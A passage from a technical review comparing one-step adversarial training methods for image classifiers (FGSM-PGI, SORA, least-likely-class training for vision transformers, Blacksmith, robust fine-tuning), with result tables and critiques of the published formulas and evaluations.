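The third version, which scored best, also keeps a running sum of each image's past gradient signs. At each epoch, it multiplies the old sum by 0.3 and adds the new signs. The sign of the result determines the starting point for the next epoch.

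As printed, these formulas make the third version almost identical to the second. The old signs add up to at most 0.3/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.43, so they cannot outweigh the newest sign, which is +1 or −1 unless the gradient is exactly zero. The measured difference between the two versions must therefore come from chance or from a code detail missing from the formulas.

FGSM-PGI also adds a penalty to the training loss. If f is the network's output, the full loss is

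$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{new}}, y) + 10\,\lVert f(x+\delta_{\text{new}}) - f(x+\delta_{\text{old}}) \rVert_2^2$$

The penalty trains the network to give similar outputs at the start and end of the step. The next table shows the effects of the penalty and the starting point separately. It reports AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured at each network's best epoch.

| Starting point | Without penalty | With penalty |
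|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 37.07% | 46.80% |
| Previous epoch | 43.39% | 47.94% |
| Running sum over epochs | 43.99% | 49.00% |

PGD training scored 48.68% in the same experiments, so FGSM-PGI matched it only with the penalty. The penalty alone added nearly ten points to random-start FGSM and prevented its collapse. Training took 73 minutes with the penalty and 51 without it, compared with 265 for PGD.

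Storing perturbations takes a lot of memory. On Tiny-ImageNet, Pan and Yao measured a peak of 18.6 GB for FGSM-PGI and 4.6 GB for plain FGSM. Training on the full ImageNet required the previous-batch version of FGSM-PGI. At 8/255, this version reached 14.33% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 12.92% for free training and zero for random-start FGSM. The ImageNet comparison included no PGD-trained network, so it does not show that FGSM-PGI matches PGD training on large images.

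### SORA: choosing the step size from the curvature

N-FGSM and FGSM-PGI keep the same step size throughout training. SORA, from June 2026, adjusts it according to how quickly the loss bends. Let g be the gradient at the noisy image and p its signs. A quadratic approximation of the loss along p is

$$L(x+\alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha \lVert g \rVert_1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, p^T H p$$

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g, which is the slope of the loss at the start of the step. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which is far too large to compute for each image. Fortunately, the attack needs only the slope at the end of the step, p·g′, where g′ is the gradient at the altered image. If the slope changes steadily from ‖g‖₁ to p·g′ over a step of size α, it reaches zero, and the loss its maximum, at

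$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{p \cdot g'}{\lVert g \rVert_1}$$

If r is 1 or more, the slope has not fallen and the formula gives no maximum, so the method uses the largest step it allows.

SORA gets g′ almost free. The weight update already needs a backward pass at the altered image, and extending that pass by one layer gives the gradient for the pixels. The information arrives too late for the current batch, so the method applies it to the next one. Each update works as follows:

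1. Add uniform noise between −ε and ε to the image and compute g there.
2. Draw a separate step size for each pixel value, uniformly between 0 and α\*, and move that value in the direction of its gradient sign. Clip only to valid brightness values.
3. Compute the loss on the altered image, update the weights and keep g′.
4. Update a running average of r, giving the new value a weight of 5%.
5. Set α\* to 0.02/(1 − r), using the running average, with a maximum of 2ε.

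The constant 0.02 replaces the changing α in the formula to keep the estimate stable. At a radius of 8/255, the maximum step is about five brightness levels when r is zero. Once r exceeds about 0.68, α\* reaches its cap of 16 levels and the average step is ε, as in N-FGSM.

On CIFAR-10, α\* stayed at the cap almost throughout training, so SORA unsurprisingly scored about the same as N-FGSM under AutoAttack (43.83% against 43.95%). PGD-10 training scored higher, at 46.15%. *SORA* did not compare its method with FGSM-PGI or LIET, the two methods that came closest to PGD across all of Pan and Yao's datasets.

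SORA's advantage is clearest on PathMNIST, a dataset of microscope images of human tissue. With each method at its standard settings, SORA scored 35.54% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and N-FGSM scored 1.90%. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. GradAlign scored at most 8.65% on PathMNIST across the five penalty strengths tested.

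The developers attribute much of the collapse to perturbations varying too little in size. But their test on PathMNIST supports adapting the step size more than randomising it. Removing the curvature formula cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random step sizes cut it only to 45.35%.

The cosine similarity between g and g′ also gives an early warning of collapse. In a plain FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Any one-step method could monitor this similarity with almost no extra computation and switch to a stronger attack when it drops.

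### A different loss helps PGD too

Another approach keeps the attack and changes the loss that the network minimises. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, use the fact that cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits whose curvature never exceeds one half. If f(x) stands for the logits and ∇L for the gradient of the loss with respect to them, the loss on the altered image can be no larger than

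$$L(f(x)) + \big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)^T \nabla L(f(x)) + \frac{1}{4}\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x) \rVert_2^2$$

Training on this bound penalises the loss on the clean image and any large change in the logits. The bound applies only to the perturbation δ that the attack found, so it does not guarantee robustness elsewhere in the ball.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the bound throughout training raised N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.17% to 47.00% and PGD training's from 48.33% to 49.91%, so the gap between them barely changed. The bound lowered random-start FGSM's accuracy from 43.34% to 38.48%. FGSM-PGI matched PGD without the bound, at 48.41%, and adding it made almost no difference.

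### The best known robustness is much higher

A ResNet-18 trained with a one-step method that matches PGD training is still open to attack on about half of the CIFAR-10 test images. By 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* had reported about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, using a much larger network and synthetic training images. That is more than 20 percentage points above any network in the FastAT Benchmark.

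Pan and Yao report that leading networks of this kind train on hundreds of millions of generated images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. They warn that these generated datasets may overlap with the test distribution and so inflate the scores. Their benchmark compares training methods at a small scale, so it does not show whether one-step training would match PGD at the larger scale.

### No least-likely target in the benchmarks

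Pan and Yao do not describe any of their methods as targeting the least-likely class, and none of the eleven one-step methods that *SORA* used for comparison targets it. These near-ties with PGD therefore provide no direct evidence about least-likely-class training.

LIET is meant to keep the true label out of the perturbation, which was also one of the original reasons for targeting the least-likely class. Its results suggest that label leaking is still worth addressing, but they do not show that targeting the least-likely class is a good way to do so.

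## Vision transformers, 2024: least-likely-class training with a random start

In 2024, when most work on one-step training used untargeted steps, Lin and colleagues returned to the least-likely target. They added uniform noise and projection, called the method one-step least-likely adversarial training, and used it in a larger defence for vision transformers. These networks cut an image into square patches and combine information across all of them, whereas convolutional networks such as ResNets start by combining neighbouring pixels. The larger defence beat PGD training in the published tests, but none of those tests isolates the effect of the least-likely target.

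### The printed formula

Lin and colleagues adapted the untargeted method of Wong and colleagues. With u for the uniform noise, their perturbation is

$$\delta = \text{clip}\big(u + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\big)$$

Kurakin and colleagues subtracted the sign of this gradient in 2016. Adding it instead moves the input away from the least-likely class, as the reversed step did in the three-class example.

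The formula also takes the gradient at the clean image x, not at the noisy image x + u, so the noise is not a true random start. Lin and colleagues print the untargeted method of Wong and colleagues with the gradient at the clean image too, and with a step of ε instead of 1.25ε.

Lin and colleagues' targeted and untargeted formulas differ only in the label, so the plus sign may be left over from the untargeted one. They call the attack targeted, so their intention is clear. However, they kept the plus sign in the conference version, and they don't link to code that would show which sign they used in practice.

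The results are weak evidence that the program used the right sign. With the wrong sign, the training images would mostly have been easier than the originals, apart from the noise, and training on noise alone gives little protection. An accuracy of 45.3% under AutoAttack would then be surprising, unless another part of the defence produced it.

### A detector and two encoders

The defence has a detector and a classifier. The classifier contains two encoders, which turn image patches into lists of numbers. The detector estimates the probability p that an image is clean, using the image and a second version of it made by guided backpropagation, a technique that shows which pixels contributed to a network's output. Lin and colleagues had noticed that perturbations too faint to see in the original image stood out in this second version.

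Training has two stages. In the first, one encoder receives clean images and the other receives perturbed copies, with 75% of the patches hidden. A decoder learns to reconstruct the images from the remaining patches, and an extra loss term pulls together the representations of each clean image and its perturbed copy. In the second stage, the method discards the decoder, freezes the detector and both encoders, and trains only a final classification block on top of them.

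The encoders produce no class probabilities in the first stage, so they cannot determine which class is least likely. Lin and colleagues do not say which network they used to determine it. If they used a separate network with fixed weights, the perturbations were closer to those of ensemble adversarial training.

From the second stage on, the system makes two copies of each image and hides a different random 45% of the patches in each. The clean encoder processes one copy and the adversarial encoder the other. For each patch i, the system combines the two results:

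$$z_i = \frac{p\,a_i\,z_i^{\text{clean}} + (1-p)\,b_i\,z_i^{\text{adv}}}{p\,a_i + (1-p)\,b_i}$$

Here a_i is 1 if the clean encoder receives the patch and 0 otherwise, and b_i is defined the same way for the adversarial encoder. A tiny minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero when neither encoder receives the patch. The average over all patches then goes to the final classifier.

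The method is meant to rely mainly on the clean encoder for clean images and on the adversarial encoder for attacked ones. But in the formula as printed, p affects only the patches that both encoders process. If only the clean encoder processes a patch, p appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

If the program draws the two masks independently, about 30% of the patches go to both encoders, 25% go to each encoder alone, and 20% go to neither. The clean encoder therefore supplies nearly a third of the visible patches even when the detector gives the image a 100% probability of being adversarial.

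### Results on CIFAR-10

Lin and colleagues compared their system with several kinds of adversarial training applied to ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer with 85.6 million weights. Their system has 54.0 million, including the decoder. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. LAS-AWP, the strongest of the other methods at 8/255, learns its attack strategy during training.

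| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.7% | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| Untargeted one-step with noise | 85.2% | 43.8% | 40.7% |
| LAS-AWP | 86.8% | 46.9% | 44.0% |
| Lin and colleagues' system | 90.3% | 49.8% | 45.3% |

The abstract reports the system's robustness as 49.8% but doesn't mention that this was measured at 4/255. At the usual radius of 8/255, its robustness was 45.3%, 3.8 points higher than PGD training and 4.6 higher than untargeted one-step training. Its leads in clean accuracy were larger, at 6.6 and 5.1 points respectively.

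The ViT-Base networks in the first two rows allow a more direct comparison of one-step and PGD training. Their gap at 8/255 is 0.8 points, compared with almost five in the matched experiments on convolutional networks. Lin and colleagues give no standard deviations, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the architecture.

Accuracy also changes strangely with the radius. Each network in the table loses about 40 points between clean images and 4/255, but only three to five more between 4/255 and 8/255. Robust accuracy usually falls more steadily. In *Make Some Noise*, for example, PGD-10 training lost more than seven points between 6/255 and 8/255. Lin and colleagues do not explain the pattern, so small differences between their scores are harder to interpret.

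On CIFAR-100, the system scored 36.9% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 31.9% for PGD training and 30.2% for untargeted one-step training. On Tiny-ImageNet, the scores were 22.6%, 17.2% and 14.1%, in the same order.

### No test of the target

The system differs from the ViT-Base networks in its architecture, pre-training, masking and detector as well as in its attack, so comparing them cannot show whether the least-likely target helped. That would require training the same system again with untargeted steps. Lin and colleagues did not do this or try any other target.

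The tests they did run suggest that the system's advantage comes from its other parts. In one, they replaced the weighting by p with a plain average of the two encoders. Clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 81.9%, and accuracy under Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), which searches automatically for an attack suited to the defence, fell from 44.5% to 38.9%. Under the same attack, the untargeted one-step network scored 39.8% and the PGD-trained network 40.3%. Without the detector's weighting, the system therefore had no advantage over either, even though the training perturbations were unchanged.

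The extra loss term in pre-training also raised accuracy under A³, from 35.7% to 41.8%, in a test that trained a linear classifier on the encoders' output.

The system's lead over PGD training therefore can't be attributed to the least-likely target. Wang and Zhang's comparison is still more informative, and in it the least-likely target did clearly worse than the alternatives.

### Why the defence needs an adapted attack

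Lin and colleagues call AutoAttack an adaptive attack, though that term usually means an attack designed around a particular defence. AutoAttack runs the same four procedures on every network. This works well for an ordinary classifier, but random masks and a detector can both interfere with it.

An attack computes each gradient for one pair of masks. The next forward pass hides different patches, so the perturbation may depend on pixels that no longer reach the encoders. An attacker can compensate by averaging the gradient over many random masks at each step, which takes more computation but gives a direction that works for most masks. Lin and colleagues do not describe this averaging. Randomness can also hurt the defence, because an attack that makes hundreds of attempts may succeed by chance on one pair of masks.

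In experiments with different amounts of masking, hiding more patches improved accuracy under A³ until about half were hidden, and then reduced it. Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to masking out part of the perturbation. But more masking would also make the attack's gradients noisier, which could raise the measured accuracy without making the system more robust, and the experiments do not separate these two effects.

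An attacker could also target the detector. A perturbation that misleads the clean encoder and makes the detector classify the image as clean would increase that encoder's influence on the answer. In the published tests, the detector was 99.4% accurate under AutoAttack at 4/255, but Lin and colleagues do not describe an attack built specifically to fool it.

Guided backpropagation also hinders attacks because it discards some of the gradients they need to follow. An attack that treats the guided version of the image as fixed will miss part of how a pixel affects the answer. A³ might have got around some of these obstacles, but without details of its search, the 45.3% under AutoAttack and the 44.5% under A³ are best read as upper bounds.

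### Collapse in transformers

Other researchers have tested one-step training on vision transformers without a detector or masks. All the experiments below use untargeted steps. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) applied the random-start method to nineteen transformers from five families. The transformers were more robust than convolutional networks with similar accuracy after ordinary training, but larger models within a family were not always more robust than smaller ones.

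Transformers can also tolerate larger radii before they collapse. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) trained ViT-Small, a smaller version of ViT-Base, on CIFAR-10. The table shows average accuracy over three runs under PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 25.7% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random-start FGSM | 26.3% | 18.8% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
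| N-FGSM | 24.8% | 17.6% | 13.4% | 0.0% |
| PGD-2 | 26.2% | 19.5% | 16.0% | 9.7% |

On vision transformers, plain FGSM training worked up to 12/255 and random-start training up to 16/255. On a PreAct ResNet-18, they had already failed at 8/255 and 10/255, respectively.

*SORA* also includes experiments with ViT-Small. On CIFAR-10, random-start FGSM and PGD-2 training both reached 22.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. The cosine similarity between the gradients before and after the training step stayed close to 1, while on ResNets it could drop to about 0.7.

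However, the random-start transformers correctly classified only 45.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images in the first study and 42.7% in the second. Their stability may be partly due to how little they had learned, since a network that barely fits the data is less likely to develop a sharply curved loss surface.

Training was not stable on every dataset either. On PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, the ViT-Small trained with a random start scored 7.24% under AutoAttack, compared with 25.74% for SORA's own method and 43.09% for PGD-2.

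More accurate transformers collapsed more easily. In *Blacksmith*, Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned ViT-Base on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. Their random-start network reached 88.7% clean accuracy at 8/255. The next table gives average accuracy over three runs under PGD-30 with three restarts.

| Training | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 9.9% | 22.6% | 19.9% | 16.4% |
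| Random-start FGSM | 43.2% | 8.9% | 18.0% | 7.6% |
| N-FGSM | 31.4% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 21.3% |
| PGD-2 | 43.5% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 15.9% |
| Blacksmith with random start | 44.5% | 37.4% | 32.1% | 24.2% |

At 8/255, random-start FGSM was level with PGD-2. At 10/255, it averaged 8.9% with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, which is consistent with one run at about 27% and two at zero. N-FGSM's result at 8/255 is similarly consistent with two runs at about 47% and one complete failure. If so, its successful runs beat PGD-2, but N-FGSM did not succeed reliably.

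The learning-rate schedule also mattered. When Salmani and colleagues used a cyclic schedule, the random-start network's robust accuracy fell to zero in all three runs at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, the method averaged only 8.8% at that radius even with the better schedule, compared with 23.4% for PGD-2.

Blacksmith, the proposed remedy, alternates at random between ordinary one-step training of the whole network and an update that uses a two-step attack. The two-step update skips most of the second half of the network and changes only the first half, so it takes about as long as a one-step update through all the layers. Blacksmith avoided collapse in every run. The version without a random start took 14,137 seconds to train, compared with 19,921 for PGD-2 and 63,649 for PGD-10.

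However, matching PGD-2 is a lower standard than matching PGD-7 or PGD-10. Salmani and colleagues report PGD-10's training time but not its robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the version of Blacksmith without a random start scored 40.5%.

### Fine-tuning networks that are already robust

One-step training is much more stable when the network is already robust before that training begins. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took two transformers that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255 and adapted them to five smaller datasets. They compared PGD-7 with FGSM that used neither a random start nor a least-likely target.

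They adapted each network in several ways. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while linear probing updates only the last layer. BitFit updates the bias terms and the last layer. Adapter inserts small new layers and trains them along with the last layer. The table shows results for Swin-B, one of the two transformers, on Caltech256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. Each figure is the highest accuracy reached during training against PGD-10 with the same radius used for training.

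| Radius | Full, FGSM | Full, PGD-7 | Linear, FGSM | Linear, PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 63.64% | 64.52% | 71.30% | 71.41% |
| 8/255 | 50.13% | 50.42% | 52.30% | 53.43% |
| 16/255 | 24.45% | 34.45% | 27.23% | 31.07% |
| 24/255 | 9.10% | 2.94% | 11.94% | 17.84% |

Full fine-tuning with FGSM was stable at 8/255 and began to overfit catastrophically at 12/255. The table shows peak scores, so it does not show any later collapse. Adapter was stable up to 12/255 and BitFit up to 16/255.

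Linear probing did not collapse even at a radius of 32/255, far above the radii at which one-step training from scratch fails. But its accuracy there was only 5.01%, compared with 10.88% for PGD-7, so the stability had little practical value. Zhao and Bagchi attribute the remaining gap to the weakness of the single step at large radii.

They suggest that training fewer weights helps because it limits how much the network's features can change. A network that cannot change its features is less able to distort the loss surface in ways that weaken the attack. Lin and colleagues also froze their encoders while training the final classifier, which might have made that stage more stable too.

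Averaged over the five datasets and four ways of adapting Swin-B, FGSM's robust accuracy was 0.39 points lower than PGD-7's at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was higher, by 0.35 and 1.21 points. The gap in robust accuracy was wider for full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where FGSM scored 57.60% and PGD-7 60.08%.

The difference was also small under AutoAttack, on 1,000 test images from each of two datasets. At 8/255, FGSM averaged 25.9% and PGD-7 averaged 26.4% on photographs of dog breeds. On photographs of flowers, they averaged 41.1% and 41.5%.

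The usual fixes, a random start and GradAlign, did not improve on plain FGSM in this setting. On Caltech256 at 8/255, plain FGSM and GradAlign both averaged 53.68% accuracy under PGD-10, while random-start FGSM averaged 53.28%. GradAlign took about 50% longer than plain FGSM.

FGSM took about a quarter of PGD-7's time overall, but the saving depended on how many weights were updated. On Caltech256 with Swin-B, PGD-7 took 3.5 times as long as FGSM for full fine-tuning (810 minutes against 231) and 5.1 times as long for linear probing (719 against 140). In linear probing, the weight update needs almost no backward pass, so the computation falls from the equivalent of 17 forward passes to about 15 for PGD-7, and from 5 to about 3 for FGSM.

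These times exclude the adversarial training on ImageNet that made the networks robust. Zhao and Bagchi did not test FGSM on transformers trained from scratch because of the computation required. In their example of collapse when training from scratch, on Caltech256 at 8/255, the network is a ResNet-50, so it differs from the fine-tuned networks in both architecture and starting weights.
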